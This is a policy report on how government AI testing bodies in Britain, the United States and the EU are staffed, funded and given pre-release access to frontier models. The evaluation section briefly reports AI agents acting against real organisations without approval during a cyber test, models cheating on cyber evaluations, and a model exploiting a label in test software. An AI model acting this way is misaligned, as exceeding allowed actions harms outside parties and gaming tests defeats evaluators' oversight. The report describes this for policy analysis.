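# Staffing and developer participation in government bodies that test frontier AI models before release

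## What government model evaluators do and what they depend on

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers of these models include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, several governments have set up technical bodies that evaluate frontier models with structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring meant to keep people from using a model to do harm. Some of these bodies have pre-release access, which means their staff can use a model before the developer offers it to the public.

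Governments mostly look for abilities that could help someone cause a disaster, and hacking is currently the clearest example. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company's GPT-6 Astra model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. In biology, the concern is practical laboratory know-how, which people normally take years to learn. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 48 percent on 156 questions about errors in unpublished lab procedures, while a strong human expert, at the 80th percentile of a group of 12 with doctorates, scored 36 percent. Chemical weapons raise much the same worry. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a trade association's summary of British test results up to late 2025, lists chemistry with biology and cyber security among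 the fields where models were improving fast, and says that models had reached or passed expert level in several areas.

Before release, a developer can still strengthen safeguards, limit the riskiest functions to a few vetted users, or wait. It has fewer of these options afterwards, and if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the model. Last year's test results are also a poor guide to this year's model. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, British government testers estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, they had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two models they tested that spring exceeded even the faster trend.

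### The testing bodies and where they sit

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. It says it tests leading models before release, informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and researches ways to reduce AI risks. It has more than 100 technical staff, the researchers and engineers who build, run and interpret evaluations. By its own count, it had tested over 30 frontier models by December 2025.

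Its American counterpart is on its third name. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI created the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

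The center has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, including making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessing foreign models.

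It has become less clear who runs the center. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to co-manage the center in spring 2026, and by October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior people to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials who said the center's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

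The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, called for a classified process for measuring cyber abilities, separate from the US center's testing. The process sets a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are above it and so count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.

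The EU AI Office is a different kind of body, with legal powers over developers. The European Commission created it in early 2024, inside its department for digital policy. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, and its powers include evaluating models itself or through outside experts.

Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, India, France and Australia have also set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies since 2024, and several of them work together on testing methods. There is little public evidence that any of them routinely tests unreleased models. For instance, the AI Security Institute's announced partnerships with Australia and France concern evaluation practice and research.

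### One test, from agreement to release

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes how the British testers work. It is old for this field, and parts of it describe what the testers hoped to do, but it covers most of the process from their own perspective.

A test begins with an agreement, which officials can propose. Testing is voluntary in Britain and the United States, so the developer decides whether to take part and with which models. This could change in Britain. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation.

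The testers do most of their preparation before they get access to the model. They work out how a given ability could lead to real harm, write tasks that measure it, and run those tasks on people or existing models to get a baseline. They also draft the report, and research directors and outside advisers review all of this work. This happens in advance because release may be imminent by the time access begins, which would leave too little time to design tests and finish them. The UK institute decides what to test for, which is much of what makes its results independent.

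Its engineers also have to build a computing environment that a capable model cannot escape, which has turned out to be hard. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without anyone's approval.

The developer chooses which version of the model to deliver, when to deliver it and how much the testers may see. The UK institute asks for the version that the public will get and a copy with its refusals and filters reduced or removed. It wants to be able to train the model further on particular tasks and to talk regularly with the developer's own testers. It also wants a guarantee that the developer will not log the test questions, since the developer could later train on them, even by accident, and spoil the test. Inside the institute, only people on a named list can see the material,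 and each company and exercise has a code name.

Next the technical staff try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They reword prompts, adjust settings, give the model software tools, train it on similar tasks and break whatever safeguards remain. If they do this badly, a dangerous model looks harmless. They decide how far to push, within the limits of their computing budgets. When the UK's AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, attack simulated computer networks, the model's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

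The tests vary in how much work they take. In the 2024 plan, automated question sets and hacking puzzles take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and write-up. If these find something worrying, staff spend another week or two on tailored elicitation and probing the model by hand. A large jump in ability requires several weeks of work with specialists in the field, and perhaps a study of whether people do a task better with the model than with an internet search.

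Then the testers have to decide what the scores mean. Language models grade many of the open-ended answers using rubrics that experts wrote, and the testers calibrate these graders against human scores. Someone also has to look at what the model did. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI found a subtler case in one of its biology tests, where the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. The transcripts showed that some interim versions had worked out the number from a label in the test software. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for retiring the test.

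The testers report to the developer, before release if there is time, so that it can fix weak safeguards. They also report to government, where ministers decide what to do with the findings. In Britain the institute works close to ministers, since it is part of a ministry and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies also work closely with the institute. The public may hear less than developers and governments do. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reports in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that in June 2026 the administration stopped the US center from publishing its model assessments.

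Developers normally decide whether to release a model. OpenAI judged Astra against its own risk framework, delayed parts of the release while it strengthened protections against misuse, and concluded that the safeguards were good enough. Governments have occasionally intervened, but not through their testing bodies. In 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The US center had apparently run its own tests only days before, but Transformer found that these seemed to have had little influence on the outcome.

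### How skilled staff and early access depend on each other

Nearly every step of a test depends on skilled people or early access to the model. Both are harder for a government to get than computing time, which it can buy, or security rules, which it can write itself.

A shortage of either staff or developer participation also makes a shortage of the other more harmful. If the testing window is short, the institute needs enough people to prepare in advance and run many tests at the same time. If the developer provides no safeguards-off version, experts have to spend part of the window getting past the safeguards, which can take a lot of work. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, that differed fortyfold in the expert effort needed to do this for certain kinds of harmful request.

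Skill helps an evaluator win access. A developer that shows outsiders an unreleased model risks leaks and gives up some of its engineers' time, so it will want something in return. The UK AI Security Institute's main offer is skill at finding weaknesses, and its testers have found some in every system they have examined. According to the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access for this work, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

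The AI Security Institute says developers keep cooperating because its evaluations are rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real risks. The institute has an interest in saying so, but there is some outside support. Transformer reviewed the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to the UK institute and none to the US center, which has less than a third as many staff. The comparison is imperfect because the US center is widely thought to have some of the best technical people in Washington, and a developer might leave some of a government's findings out of a public document.

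Third-party evaluators can also do much of what a government body does. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI gave versions of the model, including one with its safeguards turned off, to SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Four private organisations attacked the model's safeguards. In its 2024 account, the AI Security Institute argued that state testers are particularly able to use national security information in their tests. That is probably the hardest part of their work for a private firm to copy, but it requires staff who can turn such information into a usable test.

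Access in turn helps with hiring. Few places let someone study the newest models before release, and most are developers, which pay far more than governments do. The AI Security Institute therefore advertises priority access to top models to applicants, along with its funding, computing resources and colleagues. This recruitment copy shows only what the institute expects to appeal to people. But if access does attract staff and good staff do attract access, a body that loses its best testers has less to offer developers, may get later or more limited access, and then has less to offer the next recruit.

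Financial regulators have faced similar problems with regulatory sandboxes, which need officials who understand a new technology and firms willing to show it to them early. In a sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms test a new product, often on real customers, under supervision and with some rules adjusted. Firms apply by choice, and the regulator's staff follow the trial and learn how the product works. Sandboxes have also existed for longer than government bodies that test AI models. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened its sandbox in 2016 and regulators in many other countries copied it, so there is a decade of experience with staffing and with uptake, meaning how far the intended firms take part.

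## Working out how many staff and how much money testing needs

A testing body spends most of its money on staff. A simple way to estimate its budget is to list its tasks, judge how many people each one needs, multiply by the cost of employing someone, and add computing, contractors and support. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, did this for the US center in May 2026. It was arguing for a larger budget, but it showed enough of its arithmetic for others to check and reuse.

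### From one salary to $84 million

The think tank starts with a salary of $195,200, the top 2025 rate in Washington for the highest ordinary civil service grade. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone, based on NIST's 2025 budget, in which internal running costs were 1.78 times salaries. The result is $351,360 a post, or about $350,000.

It then sorts the center's tasks into four groups. Most of the tasks come from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommends the work but doesn't require it by law. Bringing frontier AI experts into government would cost $3.5 million a year, developing evaluations and standards $24.6 million, and monitoring the field and running evaluations $13.7 million. Sharing the findings, shaping international standards and working with industry would cost $10.2 million, bringing the total to $52 million a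 year. Dividing each group's cost by $351,360 gives almost exactly 10, 70, 39 and 29 posts, or 148 in all.

The other $32 million covers support staff and all non-staff costs. The think tank allows roughly one support post for every six to ten technical posts. It adds 10 percent to staff costs for overhead, then adds 10 percent of the combined total for contractors and grants and 8 percent of it for computing.

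One support post for every six to ten others would mean 15 to 25 support posts and a total cost of only $74 million to $79 million. A total of $84 million would require about 184 posts, 36 of them in leadership, operations, briefing and support. The think tank may have applied its ratio to each support team separately, which would give about 36 support posts. In the table below, the four group costs, the percentages and the total are the think tank's figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

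| Item | Posts | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing experts into government | 10 | $3.5M |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 70 | $24.6M |
| Monitoring and running evaluations | 39 | $13.7M |
| Findings, international standards, industry | 29 | $10.2M |
| Leadership and support | 36 | $12.7M |
| Overhead (10% of staff costs) | | $6.5M |
| Contractors and grants (10% of staff costs plus overhead) | | $7.1M |
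| Computing (8% of staff costs plus overhead) | | $5.7M |
| Total | 184 | $84.0M |

With all the additions included, each post costs about $456,000 a year, so dividing a proposed budget by that figure estimates how many posts it would fund. The think tank also describes a "limited" center costing $26 million, which would have about 57 posts at the same rate. It would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, but have little time to work with industry, foreign partners or the intelligence agencies.

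### Where the estimate could be wrong

The estimate depends most on the number of posts, which is a matter of judgement. The think tank spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its numbers with staffing at similar bodies, including the UK institute. It also points out that $84 million is in line with what such bodies spend, but this is weak confirmation because it had used the same bodies as a guide.

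The largest group, with 70 posts, develops evaluations and standards. The Institute for Progress expects a finished set of tests to last for many years before it needs a major update, so most of this hiring could come early and the staff could later move to other work. This looks too optimistic. If models' cyber abilities keep growing at the recent pace, hard tests will soon become easy, and most of the 70 staff would have to keep writing new ones. The institute's estimate is more cautious for research into backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and resistance to attack. The institute says many more people could usefully work on these problems, but much of the work can happen outside government.

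A critic could also object that much of the list has little to do with testing. Removing the 10 posts for bringing in experts and the 29 for standards diplomacy and industry work leaves 109, which would cost about $62 million, including their share of support, computing and other expenses. Even some of those 109 people would write standards or track how other countries use AI.

The think tank uses one salary rate for all staff, and acknowledges that it is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. Paying 20 senior researchers 50 percent more would add only about $2 million in salaries, if the hiring rules allowed it. The estimate may also count some overhead twice, because the 1.8 multiplier already reflects NIST's internal running costs and the think tank then adds another 10 percent for overhead. Without that 10 percent, the total falls to about $76 million.

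The computing budget, at $5.7 million, is probably the least certain part. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the UK institute's token limit, so a higher limit might have revealed more ability. Computing also needs to be secure. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an expanded center with 80 to 150 technical staff. The center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year.

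Some of the tests in that memo need a model's weights, so the center would have to hold a copy of the model, which would make it a target for foreign governments. The memo suggests that 128 to 512 advanced chips might be enough, far fewer than the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. But the chips would have to be in a facility that is cut off from outside networks and can withstand attacks by a hostile state. The memo cites the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that neither existing data centers nor AI companies had reached that level of security. A center that tests models on the developers' own systems could avoid most of this expense, but it couldn't run the tests that need the weights.

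In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists also proposes a cheaper kind of institution, a research center that an outside organisation would run under a long-term government contract. A prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The memo compares this with the Software Engineering Institute, an existing center of this kind, which has roughly 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 a head, less than half the $456,000 in the think tank's estimate. The Software Engineering Institute does different work, mostly for the Defense Department, but the difference in cost per head is a reason to ask how many of the 184 posts need top-grade pay.

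### What the American center has and what Congress might add

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects. Counting half of the loan, it had about $15 million for the year, enough for 33 posts at $456,000 each. That number seems about right, since the UK institute, with over 100 technical staff, is more than three times the center's size.

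The loan covered the period through September 30, 2026. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress for $27 million, with $11 million as a base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The request is almost the same as the cost of the think tank's limited center. The Institute for Progress notes that officials had prepared it before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were much better at cyberattacks than earlier models. In November, more than a month into the new fiscal year, the Associated Press story on ABC News still gave the center's allocation as $10 million a year.

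Congress has also considered writing the center into law. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would authorise up to $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. According to Transformer, a House rule prevented the increase by keeping such bills within a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. The Great American AI Act, a wider draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, included the full $100 million, but most Democrats did not support it because it would also have overridden state AI laws.

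The committee's bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it as well, according to Roll Call. If the cap stays and is low, extra money would have to go to contractors, computing or other kinds of staff.

| Funding for the US center | Per year | Posts at $456,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | up to $10M | 22 |
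| 2026 appropriation plus half the loan | $15M | 33 |
| House committee bill | $20M | 44 |
| Limited center (Institute for Progress) | $26M | 57 |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27M | 59 |
| Full center (Institute for Progress) | $84M | 184 |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100M | 219 |

People were asking for more money well before the 2026 models. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (Robusto, 2025) urged Congress to meet NIST's request for an additional $47.7 million for its AI work as a whole. OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

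The center could get some money without a new appropriation. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and the Institute for Progress estimates that NIST's leaders can move roughly 70 percent of it between projects. The Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could pay the center to run evaluations for them. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation to support NIST's work with money from charities and industry, though gifts from the companies whose models the center tests would raise doubts about its independence. One-off money is easier to spend on equipment than on permanent staff, who need a salary every year.

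### Why the British budget is both six and eight times larger

Transformer puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times the US center's, while an Associated Press story on ABC News puts it at about eight times. Both can be right, because there is more than one funding figure for each country.

The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. In a budget memorandum published in May, its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), planned to spend £60 million on research and development at the institute in 2026–27, which is £9 million, or 13 percent, less than the year before. The reduction follows the government's 2025 Spending Review, which set research budgets for four years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the settlement included £240 million for the institute, which also averages £60 million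 a year.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026. At that rate, £66 million is about $89 million, or 5.9 times the $15 million the center had with its loan. £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times the $10 million appropriation alone. The two ratios probably come from these figures. Dividing $89 million by $10 million would give almost nine.

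Both ratios may understate the difference. The UK institute has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, which DSIT funds from a separate part of its budget. Britain is also the smaller country, and the Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) announced an additional £120 million for the British institute. Spread over three years, this would raise a £60 million annual budget to £100 million, and over four years to £90 million. According to Computer Weekly, a minister said in July 2026 that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its budget may therefore no longer appear in DSIT's accounts.

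British staff figures are less precise than the funding figures. The count of technical staff, which DSIT repeats in its annual report for 2025–26, leaves out the policy, operations and strategy teams. The EU AI Office's total headcount would be misleading because it includes legal and policy staff. A fair comparison would count only its staff who work on the safety of general-purpose models.

### How many models arrive at once

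An annual budget doesn't show how testing is spread over the year. Suppose five developers each release four models a year and give the testers every model for 30 days, the longest period of early access in the US executive order of June 2026. That makes 20 tests a year, slightly more than the roughly 15 models a year tested in Britain so far, some of which were already public. The average number of models in testing on any given day would be 20 × 30 ÷ 365, or about 1.6.

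If release dates are independent of each other, the number of models in testing on a given day follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of m, the chance of exactly k models is mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!. For an average of about 1.6, this gives no models on 19 percent of days, one on 32 percent and two on 26 percent. Three or more are in testing on the remaining 23 percent, or about 83 days a year, and four or more on about 31 of those days.

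If all 39 people in the think tank's group for monitoring and running evaluations worked on these tests, each model would have about 24 of them on average, but only 13 when three models arrived together. A center with $15 million and the same mix of staff would have about seven such people, or two or three for each model when three arrived at once. Two or three people could run automated question sets, but they could hardly do the tailored elicitation and the work with outside specialists that the UK institute planned for more worrying models.

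Real releases are unlikely to be independent, since a developer whose rival has just launched a better model has a reason to bring its own launch forward. In the extreme case, all five developers deliver their models on the same day, four times a year. The average number of models in testing is still 1.6, but the testers have five at once for a third of the year and none for the rest. When all five are in testing, the 39 people can be split into teams of about eight per model.

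A shorter testing window makes overlaps rarer but does not reduce the work. If each model gets ten days and releases are independent, three or more tests would overlap on only about 2 percent of days. But each test would need three times as many people to do the same hours of work, so one release would strain the team as much as three do with a 30-day window.

Hiring enough people for the busiest weeks would leave many of them without a model to test for most of the year. Letting staff move between jobs is cheaper. If the 70 people who develop evaluations and standards can also run tests, the center has 109 people to call on, or about 22 for each of five models. Between releases, those 70 can go back to writing new tests. This works only if most of them can do both jobs, and every cluster of releases delays work on the next set of tests. Contractors could help in the busiest weeks, but they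 would need security clearance and training before the models arrive.

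## Recruiting technical staff into government

Governments that test AI models compete with AI companies for the same researchers and engineers, and the companies pay far more. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) says technical workers at top AI companies can easily get pay packages worth over a million dollars, and a few get hundreds of millions. Companies also hire faster. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says candidates in this field normally go from application to starting work in a week. In the United States, even the faster government hiring routes routinely take three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025).

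Security vetting can take even longer. The Institute for Law & AI found that a Secret-level US clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material takes six months to over a year. Past drug use can disqualify candidates or put them off applying. Only US citizens can get these clearances, which excludes many of the AI experts who work in America. The US center and the EU AI Office also require citizenship for ordinary jobs.

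Britain has removed more of these obstacles than the United States or the EU. It pays its testers well above normal civil service rates, hires almost any nationality for technical jobs, and has an arrangement with its recruitment regulator that speeds up hiring. The US center can skip some selection steps, but it still has a pay cap and a citizenship rule. The AI Office hires under the general rules for EU staff.

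### Britain's exception to open competition

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the British civil service to recruit staff on merit, through fair and open competition. Under *Recruitment Principles 2018*, published by the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, a department must advertise the job publicly, let anyone apply and judge all candidates against the same published criteria. A panel of at least two people ranks the suitable candidates, and the department must offer the job to the one who comes first. The department needs the Commission's permission to pay more than 20 percent above the advertised salary.

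These rules make it hard to give jobs to friends or political allies. They also make it hard to approach a particular researcher, agree a salary and make an offer within days, as AI companies do.

The same Act lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission has defined ten exceptions, and the UK institute uses the one for temporary appointments. That exception lets a department appoint someone for up to two years if the work is too urgent, or the job too short, for a full competition.

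Departments can often use this exception without seeking approval, but they need the Civil Service Commission's approval if the salary reaches the minimum for a director, the second-lowest grade of the senior civil service. The Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* puts that minimum at £97,000. In most departments, few people below the senior grades earn that much, but the institute pays it to mid-level engineers, so it would have needed separate approval for many of its technical hires.

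In 2024 the institute took this problem to the Commission. Its parent department argued that the team had to be set up quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the necessary AI skills did not exist elsewhere in government. The Commission agreed to try "class approvals", which give a department a fixed number of approvals before it has chosen the people. The institute can then make an offer without sending the Commission a separate case, as long as the job and the hiring process stay within agreed limits.

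One condition is that candidates go through several technical and behavioural interviews. The department must also regularly report its appointments to the Commission, which checks that the department has kept to the conditions. Every six months the Commission publishes the appointees' names, job titles and contract lengths. The pilot began with a few posts, and the Commission increased the number as the institute's reporting improved.

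The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 appointments the institute made under the arrangement over about six months in 2025. All were for 24 months, and they included research engineers, software engineers, a head of alignment and a chief information security officer. The other 18 people listed, including lawyers at the competition regulator and academics at the Foreign Office, were on secondment from outside employers. The list leaves out anyone whose name is confidential or who was paid below Pay Band 2, so the institute may have used exceptions for more people.

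The Commission says it has extended the approach to other organisations. It issued ten class approvals in 2024–25, according to its annual report (Civil Service Commission, 2025). One lets the Ministry of Defence take in Australian staff for up to five years so they can learn how to build and run nuclear-powered submarines. Another covered digital and data specialists on secondment to the Cabinet Office.

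It is hard to say how much the class approvals have helped. The Commission turned down only eight of the 461 requests it considered in 2024–25, so the institute would probably have got permission for most of its hires without the class approvals. The main benefit is likely to be speed, but the Commission's account of the pilot doesn't give hiring times from before or after it, and both the Commission and the institute had reason to present the pilot as a success.

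The AI Security Institute also still hires through open competition. In August 2026, its advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* listed six selection stages, which few candidates could complete in a week: a written application, a screening interview, a take-home exercise, a technical interview, a behavioural interview and a conversation with senior leaders.

### Pay, visas and vetting at the UK institute

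The institute pays technical staff a base salary, plus a technical allowance that brings the total closer to what they could earn elsewhere. The August 2026 advertisement gives these rates:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
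| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance is part of normal pay, and staff can spend it as they like. At Level 7, it makes up almost half of total pay. The institute also contributes 28.97 percent of base salary, excluding the allowance, to each employee's pension. At Level 7, this contribution is about £21,600 a year, equal to 15 percent of total pay.

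Total pay (base salary plus allowance) was the same in 2026 as in the AI Security Institute's 2025 advertisement, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. By 2026 the institute had raised base salaries by 8 to 12 percent and cut allowances by the same amount in pounds. A new Level 5 recruit therefore gets about £1,700 a year more in pension contributions than a year earlier, but the same total pay, which buys less after inflation.

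The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Candidates for other jobs have to meet the normal civil service rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or a permanent right to live in Britain.

Security vetting limits recruitment from abroad. The institute's careers page says that the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level, Developed Vetting, at least ten. Some jobs need no vetting, but the programme manager job in the cyber team requires Security Check clearance, one of the two lower levels. Its advertisement says candidates should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years, which is inconsistent with the two years on the careers page. With either figure,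 a researcher who moves from San Francisco could get a visa and still be unable to take some of the most sensitive jobs.

### How the US center can hire

The General Schedule, which sets pay for most white-collar federal employees, has 15 grades, and its top rate in Washington was $195,200 in 2025. NIST has its own system, with a few broad pay bands and performance-based raises, but the center's advertised pay has the same ceiling. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed an AI research scientist job at $120,579 to $195,200 in December 2025. Two months later, Fresh Gov Jobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* listed a post at the center for $121,785 to $197,200.

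The center could pay some people more by using other types of federal job. "Senior-level" and "scientific and professional" posts rank above the General Schedule and suit experts who do not manage large teams. Agencies can also fill some jobs in the excepted service, which is outside the normal competitive hiring system and sometimes has different pay rules. The Institute for Progress says the center will need these options to compete for senior researchers and team leaders, but none of the center's recent job advertisements mentions them.

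The center has used direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip several hiring steps when too few qualified people apply. The agency still advertises the job and checks that applicants meet the minimum requirements, but it does not have to score and rank them or give military veterans their usual preference. In its advertisements for the Frontier Assessment and Agent Security teams, NIST cites a severe shortage of candidates as the reason for using direct hire. NIST has had a direct-hire authority for senior scientists and engineers since 2019 (ExecutiveGov, 2019). A government-wide authority covers four AI-related occupations until the end of 2028, unless the government ends it sooner (Federal News Network, *New direct hire authority aims to assist agencies with AI talent surge*, 2024).

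Direct hire speeds up selection but does not change pay. It also applies only to the competitive service, according to *Direct Hire Authority*, from the government's personnel office (OPM). A center that wanted to use the excepted service to pay more would have to follow that service's hiring procedures instead.

The jobs are not very secure either. Appointments can be extended up to four years without a new competition. New staff may have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless the government certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest. That is a considerable risk for someone leaving a well-paid job in industry.

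Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow people from universities, other public bodies and some nonprofits, and share the cost with their employers. It cannot borrow from for-profit companies, which excludes AI developers. The Institute for Progress suggests such assignments as a stopgap for the center. Agencies can also appoint outside experts and consultants, including people from companies, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that these appointees may not do work that regular employees already do. This could prevent them from running the center's ordinary evaluations.

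NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements and nonprofit collaborations among other ways to work with the center. A guest researcher works at NIST while employed elsewhere. The center's Applied Systems team also takes part in a National Academies programme that places researchers in federal laboratories. NIST doesn't say how many people have come through these routes.

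The US government announced the Tech Force in December 2025 and plans to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, on two-year contracts paying roughly $150,000 to $200,000, according to Global Government Forum's *US government launches Tech Force to bring in digital talent*. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026) sets the rules for the department, which contains NIST. Fellows normally join at grade 14 of the General Schedule, in the excepted service, and can stay for up to four years. Technology companies can nominate their own employees. Candidates take a standardised technical test before structured interviews, so the department does not need its own AI experts for the first round of screening.

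The Tech Force could suit the center, but there is no public sign that the center has taken any fellows. The department's rules do not mention the center. They describe jobs for software engineers, data engineers and product managers, who would mainly modernise government computer systems and help agencies adopt AI.

For now, money probably limits the center more than hiring rules do. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, 2026, lists six teams, none of them hiring. That date was also the last day covered by the center's $10 million technology loan.

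### Temporary contracts at the EU AI Office

Besides permanent officials, the European Commission employs temporary agents, who work in the same grades as permanent officials, and contract agents, who have a separate pay scale and usually shorter contracts. The Commission's *Team Leader Technical Requirements, Conformity Assessment and Regulated Products* (2025), for instance, advertised an AI Office post to temporary agents in grades AD5 to AD12, which range from graduate entry level to quite senior staff.

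The AI Office's next large round of hiring is for contract agents. In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the European Commission expects about 40 openings during 2027 for technology specialists, lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, but does not specify how many will be technical. The first contract lasts a year, and extensions can bring the total to six years.

Applicants to the EU's AI Office must be EU citizens and know two EU languages. They register in a general EU recruitment database and fill in a separate form for the AI Office, which was due by September 8, 2026. When a job opens, staff search the forms for good matches and may invite them to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer. The Commission may postpone or cancel the hiring, depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's next long-term budget, so some applicants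 could wait more than a year to learn whether there is a job for them.

Seconded national experts are another possible source of staff. They are usually national civil servants who work at the Commission for a few years while their home employer keeps paying their salary. Secondment could bring in people from national cybersecurity agencies without the EU paying their salaries, but only if those agencies can spare them. It would do little to attract researchers from AI companies.

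In 2025 Transformer found the AI Office struggling to fill important technical jobs. Risto Uuk, of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, said some candidates had taken other jobs while waiting for the office to process their applications. Pressure to balance the 27 EU nationalities slowed hiring further. Siddhi Pal, of the think tank Interface, said there were few AI experts with European citizenship, and that those in demand often moved to the United States or preferred European cities with more AI companies than Brussels.

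The most striking vacancy was for a lead scientific adviser, who would guide the testing of general-purpose models. The job was still empty about nine months after applications closed in December 2024. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024) estimated the basic salary at €162,000 to €180,000 a year. At recent exchange rates, the top of that range is about $213,000, more than the highest advertised salary at either the UK institute or the US center. Lower pay than other governments offered therefore cannot explain the vacancy, though AI companies would still have paid much more.

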